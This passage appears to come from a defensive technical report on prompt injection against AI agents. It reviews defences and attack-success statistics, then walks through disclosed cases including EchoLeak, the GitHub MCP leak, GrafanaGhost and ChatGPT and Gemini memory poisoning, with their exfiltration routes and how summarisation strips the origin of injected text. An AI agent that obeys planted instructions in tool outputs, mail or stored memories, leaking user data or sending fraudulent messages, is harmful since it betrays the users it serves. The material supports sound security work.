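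Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Attackers who see why an attempt failed can write a better one, and those who spread attempts over many tasks will find the vulnerable tasks sooner. But a burst of failures may alert the operator, who can then block the sender. The formula gives a rough estimate, and the real risk may be higher or lower.

The number of attempts also affects how much a score of zero shows. If the true success rate is above about 3/n, n independent attempts will produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. In Anthropic's browsing test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1,100 attempts with all its protections on, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27%. If the ten attempts in each environment tend to succeed or fail together, the test has closer to 110 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 2.7%.

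### Defences that act on the model or the text

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. They show it examples where text from a less trusted source conflicts with an instruction from a more trusted one, and reward it for following the more trusted source. Some methods, such as StruQ, also train the model to recognise a special separator around data. OpenAI also trains its production models using GPT-Red, an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

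That improvement concerns direct injection, and in the scores above, models do less well when the injected text comes through a tool. The model's developer bears most of the cost. OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. Application owners pay nothing extra per request, but Yu and colleagues point out that those who fine-tune a model privately have to repeat the work whenever the base model changes.

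Marking outside text takes much less computation. The application puts delimiters around each tool output and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. A related method repeats the user's request after the tool output, so that the model reads it last. Both add only a few words to the context window. Yu and colleagues compared them with other defences on AgentDojo, using three open models. Both did worse than a filter that chose the necessary tools in advance, and even that filter let through three to six attacks per 100 completed tasks. The weakness of marking is unsurprising, since Ye and colleagues had found that a text's style can affect a model more than the label around it.

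Yu and colleagues' own defence removes most of the text that a tool returns. Before the agent calls a tool, the application asks a model what data the call should return, in what format, and what limits the values should satisfy. After the call, a model extracts only the data that fit this description. For example, if the company assistant needs a supplier's email address, it might call a tool that returns the whole contact record, including a comments field that the supplier can edit. The extraction step passes on the address and drops the comments, including any instructions planted there.

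This doesn't work for a request to summarise a letter, because the assistant needs the whole letter. For such cases, Yu and colleagues added a second step that shows the text to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the application rejects the text or asks the model to remove the part that caused the call. With both steps, the average attack success rate fell below 1%, and the ratio of attacks to completed tasks was between 0.2% and 1%. The agents completed a moderate share of their tasks, and each tool result required extra model calls.

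The experiment used three standard attacks from AgentDojo, which would not reveal some of the method's gaps. Yu and colleagues argue that injected instructions cannot meet the format requirements. That is plausible for a date or an age, but a field for names or notes accepts almost any words. A false bank account number also has the right format, so the parser would pass it on. The second step can miss text that affects the agent only later in a task, and it may remove a legitimate request to arrange a meeting. The method probably works best where tools return short, predictable values.

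Classifiers try to detect hostile text without changing it. The detector that Yu and colleagues used for comparison is a small, separately trained model that scores each text for risk and rejects those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless documents. Many defences that He and colleagues studied almost eliminated familiar attacks but gave limited protection when the planted text looked like part of a routine workflow.

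Anthropic's detectors cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% against Claude Sonnet 5. In screen control, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts with or without the detectors. The large reduction for Fable 5.1 in coding still did little to stop a persistent attacker, who succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

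In the browsing test, Anthropic combined the detectors with a second classifier that examines the agent's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, and only one succeeded across the four models tested, against the older Fable 5. These classifiers have to run on every tool result or call, and false alarms will interrupt legitimate work. The published tables give only attack rates, so a company considering the classifiers should measure how many of its ordinary tasks they stop.

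### Testing what caused a tool call

He and colleagues' AttriGuard doesn't try to decide whether a text looks hostile. It tests whether the agent would still make a proposed call if the outside text had less power to steer it. In the notation of the agent loop, the model M proposes the call C(t+1) from the task T and the earlier calls and outputs. AttriGuard then runs the model again with edited outputs, written here as O1\*, O2\* and so on, which keep the relevant facts but weaken anything that could direct the agent:

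C\*(t+1) = M(T, (C1, O1\*), ..., (Ct, Ot\*)).

If the two calls have the same purpose, the application carries out the first. If the call disappears or changes substantially in the second run, AttriGuard attributes it to the outside text and blocks it. Suppose a clerk asks the company assistant to answer a supplier's email, and the email also contains a planted request for customer files. The reply should appear in both runs, but the call that sends the files should disappear from the second because nothing in the clerk's request supports it.

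The second run keeps the earlier calls C1 to Ct unchanged. Otherwise the two runs could differ for harmless reasons, and it would be unclear what caused a difference in the next call. AttriGuard also prepares several edited versions of the outputs, because a light edit may leave the steering text in place and a heavy one may remove facts the task needs. Its comparison tolerates changes in wording, which are normal when a model writes the same message twice, but aims to catch a changed recipient or amount.

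Across four models and two benchmarks, no standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard. Agents using it completed about 3% fewer tasks than without a defence and used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it reduced utility by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens. It plans the agent's actions before reading any outside text, so it belongs with controls outside the model.

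He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and many chances to revise its text. The attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well in the fixed tests. This is good evidence that AttriGuard is harder to evade than the alternatives. It is weaker evidence that attacks would succeed at most 6.6% of the time, because AttriGuard's designers ran the attack themselves, using a method adapted from other researchers' framework, and they acknowledge that AttriGuard offers no proof of security. AttriGuard also examines only tool calls, so it would not check a biased summary that planted text caused the assistant to write without calling a tool.

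AgentSentry, by Zhang and colleagues, addresses influence that builds up over several steps. An agent may read a planted instruction early in a task and act on it only when it later has a reason to send a message. Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry saves the state of the session and replays the next decision under four conditions. The conditions differ only in the user's request and the outside content, and none of the replayed calls takes effect. The main comparison keeps the user's request and replaces the outside content with a cleaned version. AgentSentry combines results from several neighbouring steps, so it can detect a gradual shift even when no single step is conclusive.

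When AgentSentry finds that a proposed action depends on the outside content, it removes the instructions from that content, keeps the evidence the task needs and has the agent revise its action. The agent can then finish the user's task, which it often cannot do if a defence only blocks the call. On AgentDojo, with three models and three families of attack, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 76.10% of their tasks while under attack. With the strongest competing defence for each model, an average of 1.54% to 7.26% of attacks succeeded, and agents completed 1.84 to 7.60 percentage points fewer tasks.

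AgentSentry also raised false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of cases without an attack, which would be two to five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. At those rates, an assistant that handles 1,000 requests without an attack each day would face about 20 to 50 unnecessary interventions. The replays add computation at every step that returns outside content, though the great majority of those steps contain no attack. A company might therefore use them only for agents that can send mail or change records.

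### Attackers who adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic accepts that fixed tests can create false confidence, but says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker. Shade, the attacker in those tests, trains on the same scenarios it later attacks and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and every extra attempt increases the chance of detection. OpenAI argues that developers can adapt too, by training stronger automated attackers and using them to improve each new model.

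Anthropic's reply is a good reason not to read 56.87% as the chance that an ordinary email will take over a coding agent, but it is less convincing for widely used products. The browsing attacks that testers developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on several later models when the safeguards were off, so an attacker may not need access to the exact target. An attacker also doesn't need many tries at one person. Anthropic notes that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and each recipient's operator would see only one attempt.

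Anthropic also relies on two layers, one that checks incoming text and one that checks outgoing actions, and an attack must defeat each separately. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Testing the combined system can distinguish these cases, but only for the attacks the testers thought to include. For an agent that can make payments or delete records, a reviewer should therefore assume that an injected instruction will eventually get through, and rely on controls outside the model to limit what that instruction can do.

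## Tracing what one injected instruction can cause within a session

A reviewer who assumes that an injected instruction will eventually get through can then ask how much damage it could do before the session ends, which depends mostly on the agent's tools and permissions. For example, an instruction that only makes a read-only assistant write an odd summary might make an assistant that can also send mail email a customer list to an attacker.

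A chained effect is harm that takes several steps, each using the result of the one before. To trace one, the reviewer starts at an entry point and assumes that the model follows the planted instructions. After each step, the reviewer checks what the agent can now read, what it can change, and where it can send data, because these can change during the session. Suppose a supplier's email contains an instruction for the company assistant to collect customers' addresses. At first the context window contains the email but no addresses. After one search of the shared documents it contains both, and the model can copy anything in the window into its next tool call.

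Reviewers can easily overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. A mail tool is an obvious one, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any web request can also do this, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. The web address can contain the data, which whoever runs the server can read when the request arrives.

A chain causes its harm only if every step works. If a₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, and each later a is the chance that its step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, the chance for the whole chain is

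P = a₁ × a₂ × ... × aₖ.

Suppose the clerk's request brings the hostile email into the context window 90% of the time, the model obeys it 3% of the time, the search finds the addresses 80% of the time, and the mail tool always sends. The chain then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 1, or about 2.2%, of sessions. That rate would fall to about 0.2% if the model obeyed a tenth as often, and to zero if the mail tool could not write to outside addresses, however persuasive the email was. Any other way the assistant could send the addresses out is a separate chain with its own probability, which the reviewer also has to trace.

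### The confused deputy

David C compared language models to a confused deputy, a much older idea. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, explains what went wrong. The compiler recorded each customer's use in a billing file that it could change but customers could not. When a customer named that file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler held both its own authority and the customer's, and it used its own for a request the customer had no right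 to make.

The company assistant is in the same position. The document store checks whether the assistant may read customer records, and the mail server checks whether it may send mail. Both checks succeed whether the clerk or a supplier's email prompted the action. Dong and colleagues describe this as a gap between access and authorization. Tool permissions usually determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which information it may put into the call, for what purpose, or for which recipient.

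Tymshare's programmers could have made the compiler use the customer's authority whenever it wrote to a file the customer had named. The same fix is harder for an assistant, because the clerk's words and the supplier's words are both in the context window before the model writes its call, and the finished call doesn't show which of them caused it. A reviewer should therefore note whose permissions each step of a chain uses, and whether the person who wrote the planted text could have taken that step directly.

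### The lethal trifecta, and harms that need less

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an agent is at risk of data theft: it is if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by closing the route the data took out. A vendor can do this for its own product, but not for a user who connects one company's mail tool to another company's web browser.

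The company assistant has all three capabilities, since it reads customer records, reads mail from strangers, and sends mail. Removing any one of them would prevent an outsider from using the assistant to steal data, provided that the reviewer has found every route that gives the assistant that capability.

The test is less useful for other kinds of harm. An agent that reads untrusted content and has write access to a company's files can delete them without sending any data out. Hardy's compiler destroyed billing records in this way. An agent that reads untrusted content and can send messages can send customers fraudulent ones from an employee's account, and these don't need to contain any private data.

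*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists several demonstrations where the main harm was not theft. In one, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate devices in a user's home. In another, hostile input made an application change a database table. In November 2024, a participant in a public contest persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. This was not an indirect injection, since the participant wrote to Freysa directly, but the transfer happened because the agent was authorized to make payments and accepted text from strangers.

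Willison offered the trifecta as a warning about stolen data, so these cases don't contradict him, but they do show that an agent with only two of the trifecta's elements may still be unsafe. The trifecta covers two of the three tracing questions, what the agent can read and where it can send data, but a reviewer also needs to ask what the agent can change.

### EchoLeak

The three disclosed cases below all end in data theft, but they differ in how the data gets out and how much the user has to do. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best documented. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months studying how Copilot worked and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

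Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the chain in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing an injected instruction. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, and retrieval places the email in the context window alongside internal material. Copilot's answer includes an image whose URL contains some of that material. The employee's mail or chat program automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the data out.

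Copilot could not send email on its own, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way to get data out, but the program that displayed its answers provided one. Microsoft had three defences, and the researchers worked on each until they found a way past it. The classifier for injected instructions missed the email, and the filter that removed outside links didn't recognise one way of writing them. The list of sites from which the program could load pictures included a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other sites.

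People called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the employee still had to ask Copilot a question. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Copilot scanned mail in the background, which suggests that the question was unnecessary. The chain could start more often if no question was needed, but either way the employee would have no reason to suspect anything.

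*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that did require a click. An email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and put the results, invisibly, into a link. The attack was reported in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft from a production system, which is hard to reconcile with this earlier attack or with the Bing Chat demonstrations of 2023. Calling it the first zero-click case is easier to defend, though Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products.

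Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025, found further problems, and deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to act. Microsoft knew of no exploitation, and neither did the US cybersecurity agency, according to its June 2025 entry in the vulnerability record (reproduced in GCVE, 2025). Microsoft did not dispute the finding. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for a fix.

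The same record shows why Microsoft rated the flaw more severe than the US National Vulnerability Database did. Both rated the attack as equally easy to start, but only Microsoft's score includes damage beyond the vulnerable component and the possibility that an attacker could alter some data.

ShadowLeak, the similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, shows why a reviewer should also ask which computer makes the outgoing request. In EchoLeak the employee's own program made it, whereas in ShadowLeak OpenAI's service did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the ShadowLeak request might therefore not appear in the user's browser or in the company's records of its own machines. A company that monitored only its own network could miss the theft.

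### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent work with them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, May 2025) showed how the agent could copy information from a private repository to a public one.

Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing an injected instruction and then, acting as the repository's owner, asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the researchers' issue, looked through the owner's private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could see. The published details included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The owner was a test account the researchers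 had set up, so nobody was harmed.

No part of the system was broken. The owner had given the agent access to both kinds of repository, and coding agents routinely read issues and propose changes. Invariant Labs said that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. Invariant Labs sells a product that restricts what agents can do, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the demonstration supports it.

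Claude Desktop, the agent's program, asked for permission before each tool call by default, so a careful owner could have stopped the chain when the agent first tried to open a private repository. Invariant Labs observed that many users choose to allow every call, and DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that seeing every request protects users only if they check the details. After approving dozens of harmless calls, few people will read the next one closely.

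In August 2025, after the demonstration, GitHub (2025) announced that the server it hosts would scan tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and block them by default. This would not have stopped the demonstration, because the scan would not have detected a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues by default, but this does not remove instructions written in visible text.

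The December release also added an optional Lockdown mode, which comes closer to ending the chain. In a public repository, it shows the agent only text from people who have permission to change the code. This blocks all issues from strangers, including genuine bug reports, which are the reason many public projects have an issue list. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) records a later flaw in Lockdown mode, similar to a confused deputy problem. When several people shared one server, the server used the first person's credentials for everyone's Lockdown checks.

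### GrafanaGhost

Companies use the program Grafana to display financial figures, system logs and other operational data. In April 2026, Noma Security announced a flaw in Grafana's AI assistant that Noma named GrafanaGhost. According to SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, hostile text from outside could again leak data through an image, by leading the assistant to display one from an attacker's server with company data in the image's address. Grafana checked image addresses and the model had been refusing suspicious instructions, but Noma found a way around both.

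Noma, which found the attack, and Grafana Labs, the vendor, disagree about what the user had to do. Noma said the attack needed no user interaction and ran in the background. Grafana Labs' security chief, Joe McManus, rejected both claims in CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*. He said the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after the assistant had pointed them out. Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and that the user saw no warning, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Grafana patches AI bug that could have leaked user data*.

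An attacker would need an unusually cooperative victim if Grafana is right, but if Noma is right, someone reading logs could lose data without knowing it. The press reports can't settle this because they don't include a recording or a full log of a session. The result may also depend on the installation. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that it matters whether the AI features are on and whether outgoing connections are restricted.

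Both sides agree that the component that displays images had a fault, and Grafana fixed it. Grafana Labs said that it had no evidence of real attacks and that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud, its hosted version. The agreed fault is more useful to a reviewer than the disputed part, because this chain fails if the assistant's display can't load images from outside servers, regardless of how many times the user has to approve it.

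### The comparison with malware

Security analysts often divide an attack into stages, called a kill chain, so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues apply this idea to prompt injection. They call the injected text "promptware" and describe seven stages:

1. Initial access, when the text enters the context window.
2. Privilege escalation, when it gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid.
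3. Reconnaissance, when it uses the model to find out what data and tools are available.
4. Persistence, when it survives into later sessions.
5. Command and control, when the attacker sends new instructions to an agent that is already compromised.
6. Lateral movement, when the effects spread to other applications, agents or users.
7. Actions on objective, when the attacker gets the intended result.

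The comparison is useful because it draws attention to what happens after an injection succeeds. In ordinary hacking, attackers usually study a target before they break in, but with prompt injection this can happen afterwards, because the model can list its own tools. Text on a web page can therefore be dangerous even if its author doesn't know which agents will read it. The comparison also shows that some stages depend on others. Command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet, so a reviewer can rule it out for an agent that lacks either.

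Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In their abstract, they report that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they say at least 15. Their table supports the higher figure. They conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five.

The evidence for that trend is weaker than it looks, because the count depends on how the stages are defined. EchoLeak is counted as having four stages, including persistence, because the hostile email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. A hostile web page also stays online until an agent reads it, but the 2023 attacks on Bing Chat are not counted as persistent. EchoLeak is also counted as escalating privileges because Copilot automatically mixed outside and internal text, which differs considerably from the jailbreaking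 that defines that stage. Most of the 36 cases are also demonstrations by researchers, so a rise in their complexity shows what researchers have learned to do, not whether criminals are doing the same.

The number of stages is also a poor guide to severity. The Freysa contest involved three stages and moved real money, while EchoLeak had four and no known victims. An agent that deletes a folder because of an instruction in an email has gone almost directly from the first stage to the last. Brodt and colleagues warn that their model is "not a rigid taxonomy" and that attackers may skip or combine stages.

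The word "malware" can also mislead because malware is code, which a computer runs the same way each time and antivirus software can often recognise and remove. Injected text works only if the model follows it, so it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The GitHub case involved only an issue, a trusted agent and a series of permitted calls, so there was no malicious program to find. *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies injected text by how attackers construct it, excludes reconnaissance and command and control from its scheme because they describe the course of an attack, not its wording. The seven stages work best as a list of questions to ask about a particular application, and several of the stages will not be possible there.

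### What the user can tell from the reply

A user who notices an unwanted action may still limit the harm, for example by changing a password or warning a customer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines whether the agent's final reply gives the user that chance. It divides successful attacks into overt ones, where the reply gives some sign of the injected action, and covert ones, where it gives none. The attack success rate is the sum of the overt and covert rates.

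The study tested 949 combinations of user task and injected task from AgentDojo on four older models. With the existing attack that was best at staying hidden, between 50% and 83% of successful attacks were hidden from the user, depending on the model. With a different attack on one of the same models, only about 8% were. Users can therefore be much less likely to discover one attack than another with a similar success rate. The study also showed that an attacker can deliberately make successful attacks more likely to stay hidden.

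Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how these agents write their replies. A reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last, so it may omit an action from earlier in the session even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Defences made successful attacks rarer, but didn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to see. One defence checked whether each tool call served the user's task. On two of the four models, more than 90% of the attacks of the same existing form that got past it were covert. A lack of user complaints is therefore weak evidence that a filter is working.

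No real users took part in the study. A language model judged whether each reply disclosed the injected action, and the researchers compared a sample of its judgements with those of human reviewers. A person might overlook a disclosure that the judge counted, so the overt rate probably overstates how often users would notice the action from the reply alone. However, each test was a single request, and a user might discover the action later in a longer conversation or in the sent mail folder. The study also did not examine the intermediate steps that some agents show. A reviewer should check what the application displays and whether it records the full contents of every tool call for someone else to inspect, since few users will read them all.

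### Chains in the company assistant

The table traces six chains through the company assistant, and the last column gives the step whose removal ends each one. Several chains start with reading outside mail. Removing that step would defeat much of the assistant's purpose, so for those chains the table marks a later step that the company would lose less by removing.

| Harm | Chain | Step whose removal ends it |
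|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen by mail | A supplier's email enters the context window; the assistant searches for customer records; it mails them out | Sending to an outside address that the clerk has not approved |
| Customer data stolen through the display | The same first two steps; the assistant puts the records into the address of a picture in its reply; the clerk's screen loads the picture | Automatic loading of pictures from outside servers |
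| Mail stolen through the search tool | A hostile tool description enters the context window; the assistant copies mail into a search query; the query reaches the vendor's server | Sending queries to a server outside the company |
| Fraudulent message to a customer | A search retrieves a hostile support ticket; the assistant writes to another customer from an employee's address | Sending before the clerk has approved the recipient and the text |
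| Misdirected payment | A supplier's price list contains a false account number; the assistant repeats it; the clerk pays | Paying without checking the number against a record that suppliers cannot edit |
| Lost notes | A hostile email enters the context window; the assistant overwrites its saved notes | Permission to overwrite notes |

The first two chains begin with the same steps, but blocking outside mail stops only the first. The second would not appear in the inventory of tools, because the chat window is not a tool. A reviewer can test for it by having the assistant display a harmless picture from a server the company controls and checking whether the server received a request. If the window also shows clickable links, data could still get out when the clerk clicks one.

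The search tool is easy to misclassify as read-only, but an outside vendor runs it, so every query sends some text to that vendor. A normal query might contain three or four words, but an injected instruction could lead the assistant to put a whole email into the query and so send it to the vendor. Moving the search software to the company's own server would end this chain, as long as that server could not pass the queries on.

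Requiring the clerk's approval stops the two chains that depend on sending mail, but only if the clerk can see the full recipient address and text, and reads them. Users who are asked for approval 50 times a day will probably learn to click "yes" automatically. It would be better to let routine replies to known customers go without approval and require it only for unusual recipients, though the fraudulent message in the table goes to a known customer and would then get through.

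The payment chain relies on a planted falsehood, not an injected instruction, so the safeguard against it belongs in the company's payment procedure. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, labels several of these failures separately, and one chain may fall under more than one label.

Tracing also rules out some harms. The assistant has no tool for deleting mail or editing shared documents, so an injected instruction to do either fails at the first tool call. Inside the company, it can change only its notes. Removing its permission to overwrite them would protect the existing notes, but the assistant could still add a new one, which would remain after the session ends.

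## Checking whether injected text is stored and read again later

The company assistant's saved notes allow re-entry, which happens when an agent writes something influenced by outside text and a later step or session reads it back as trusted information. OWASP lists this problem as memory and context poisoning.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe re-entry as three events in a fixed order:

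W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃).

The pattern to check for is a write W that puts text influenced by an outside source into a store f, a later read R that places the contents of f in the context window, and then a risky action A. Weeks of ordinary work may separate these steps. A list of permissions doesn't reveal the pattern, because an agent that can read and write a notes file is safe until outside text gets into the file.

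In re-entry, the agent has made a new copy of the injected text under its own name. A hostile email that stays in the mailbox may also reach the model twice, but it appears each time as mail from a supplier.

### Where agents read back what they wrote

Zha and Wang analysed the code of three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 places an agent could write to whose contents would later enter its context window. The table compares six kinds of place in typical designs. Products differ, so a reviewer should check each answer in the table against the actual application.

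| Place | Who reads it next | How long it lasts | Is its origin still recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The same agent, at every later step | Until the session ends or the application shortens the history | Partly; tool outputs keep their role, but replies and calls they influenced look like the agent's own |
| Summary of the history | The same agent, once the summary replaces the history | The rest of the session, and longer if a later summary repeats it | Often not |
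| Long-term memory | Later sessions, usually for the same user | Until someone deletes it or the memory system rewrites it | Only if the application stores a source with each entry |
| Shared document store | Any user or agent whose question retrieves it | Until someone edits or removes the file | The file may name the account that saved it, but not the outsider whose text the agent used |
| Configuration files loaded at the start | Every later session in that project | Until someone edits the file | Usually not |
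| Task lists | The next run, often with no user present | Until the task is done, or indefinitely if it recurs | Usually not; only the task remains |

Conversation history is short-lived, but the model reads it most often. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four-step runs on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the model processing the text again at each later decision. That probably explains part of it, but a successful attack can itself add steps, so some runs may be longer because the attack worked.

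Configuration files can carry injected text into later sessions. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out that a project instruction file that the agent can edit may load as a user message in the next session. Text that the agent copied from a web page into that file would then have the user's authority.

### How summarizing removes the origin

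Suppose a supplier emails the company to ask that copies of all invoices go to a second address. After a long session, the application has a model summarise the conversation, and the model writes that invoices go to both addresses. The summary keeps the practical point, as it should, but it presents the supplier's request as company practice, and the agent can no longer see who made the request.

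Programmers call this step compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Codex and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each time, the application inserted the model-written summary as a user message.

Fei and colleagues then examined the consequences for Progent, a program that works out from the user's request which actions an agent may take. In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When Progent next derives permissions, it treats the summary as the user's request and allows the payment. This failure occurred in a variant of Progent that derives permissions for each request, whereas the standard version derives them only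 once per session. Fei and colleagues used the variant because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks with the standard version, compared with 68% with the variant.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarizing code of nine coding agents. Five turn the conversation into plain text before summarizing it, and planted text appeared in their summaries as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of tests. This never happened with the other four, which keep each message's role in a separate field. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security vendor, but the difference between the two designs is too large to depend much on who ran the tests.

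Codex is one of the four. This only seems to conflict with the findings of Fei and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different stages of summarisation. Codex keeps the roles when it sends the conversation to the summariser, so the summary can record in words that a statement came from a document. It then places the summary in a user message, where a program such as Progent treats all of it as coming from the user. A reviewer therefore has to check both what the summariser receives and where its output goes.

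A better summariser solves only part of the problem. Fei and colleagues found that the strongest models usually marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false data. In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different one. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the planted account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

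They also proved a limit on any system that sees text without its author. Let p_L be the chance that the system accepts an account number when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the chance when an attacker wrote it. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of what the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker copies the usual format of a supplier's notice and picks a plausible number, TV is close to 0, and a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices will accept about 95% of forged ones. Injected instructions are easier to catch because genuine notices seldom contain commands to a language model. For false data, the application has to keep a record of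 the author outside the text.

### The ChatGPT and Gemini demonstrations

In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported to OpenAI that a website or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In June Rehberger submitted a fuller demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A single web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac application send the user's later conversations, including those in new sessions, to an outside server. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out, but outside text could still create memories.

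Rehberger reported a similar problem in Google's Gemini in December 2024. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) dates the public reports to February 2025. After a user asked for a summary of a document and continued the conversation, Gemini saved invented personal details, including a false age. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the false details. Google had responded to earlier attacks by restricting the links Gemini could display, but Techzine reports that this did not solve the injection problem.

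Nassi, Cohen and Yair considered the risk to Gemini's users more serious. They demonstrated 14 attacks, some of which left permanent false memories, and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. That figure also covers data theft and control of home devices, so it doesn't directly contradict Google's rating of one memory flaw. They reassessed the risks after Google deployed mitigations.

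In January 2026, the security company Radware announced another attack chain against ChatGPT, which it called ZombieAgent. Radware said the flaw could let an attacker persist in an agent's memory and take data without any action by the user. OpenAI had received the report in September 2025 and released a fix on 16 December, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's first fix, in 2024, had closed one route for extracting data, so it is unsurprising that someone found another way to exploit the memory.

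### Whether stored text comes back

The demonstrations show that an injected instruction can be stored and read again later, but it may still have no effect. A later session may never retrieve it, newer entries may replace or outrank it, or the model may read it and ignore it. Several studies from 2026 measured these stages separately.

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 486 test cases on five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance applications. They gave the agent a hostile request, ended the session, and started a new one that kept only the saved files and memories. On average, agents stored the planted content in 77% of cases. They read it in a later session in 86% of those cases, and acted on it in 65% of the cases where they read it. Overall, 42% of attempts succeeded.

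Stored text came back every time when it was in a place the application always loads, and about half the time when the agent had to search for it. Most of the misses happened because the agent never ran a search. The objection that stored text may never come back is therefore reasonable for a searchable archive, but not for a notes file that the application loads every session.

Retrieval also depends on what the user asks. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users and tested six models in new sessions. A separate model chose which memories to load, and it selected the planted one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The low rate for unrelated requests offers little protection, because a false memory about payments, for example, does its damage when someone asks about payments.

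### Whether it wears off

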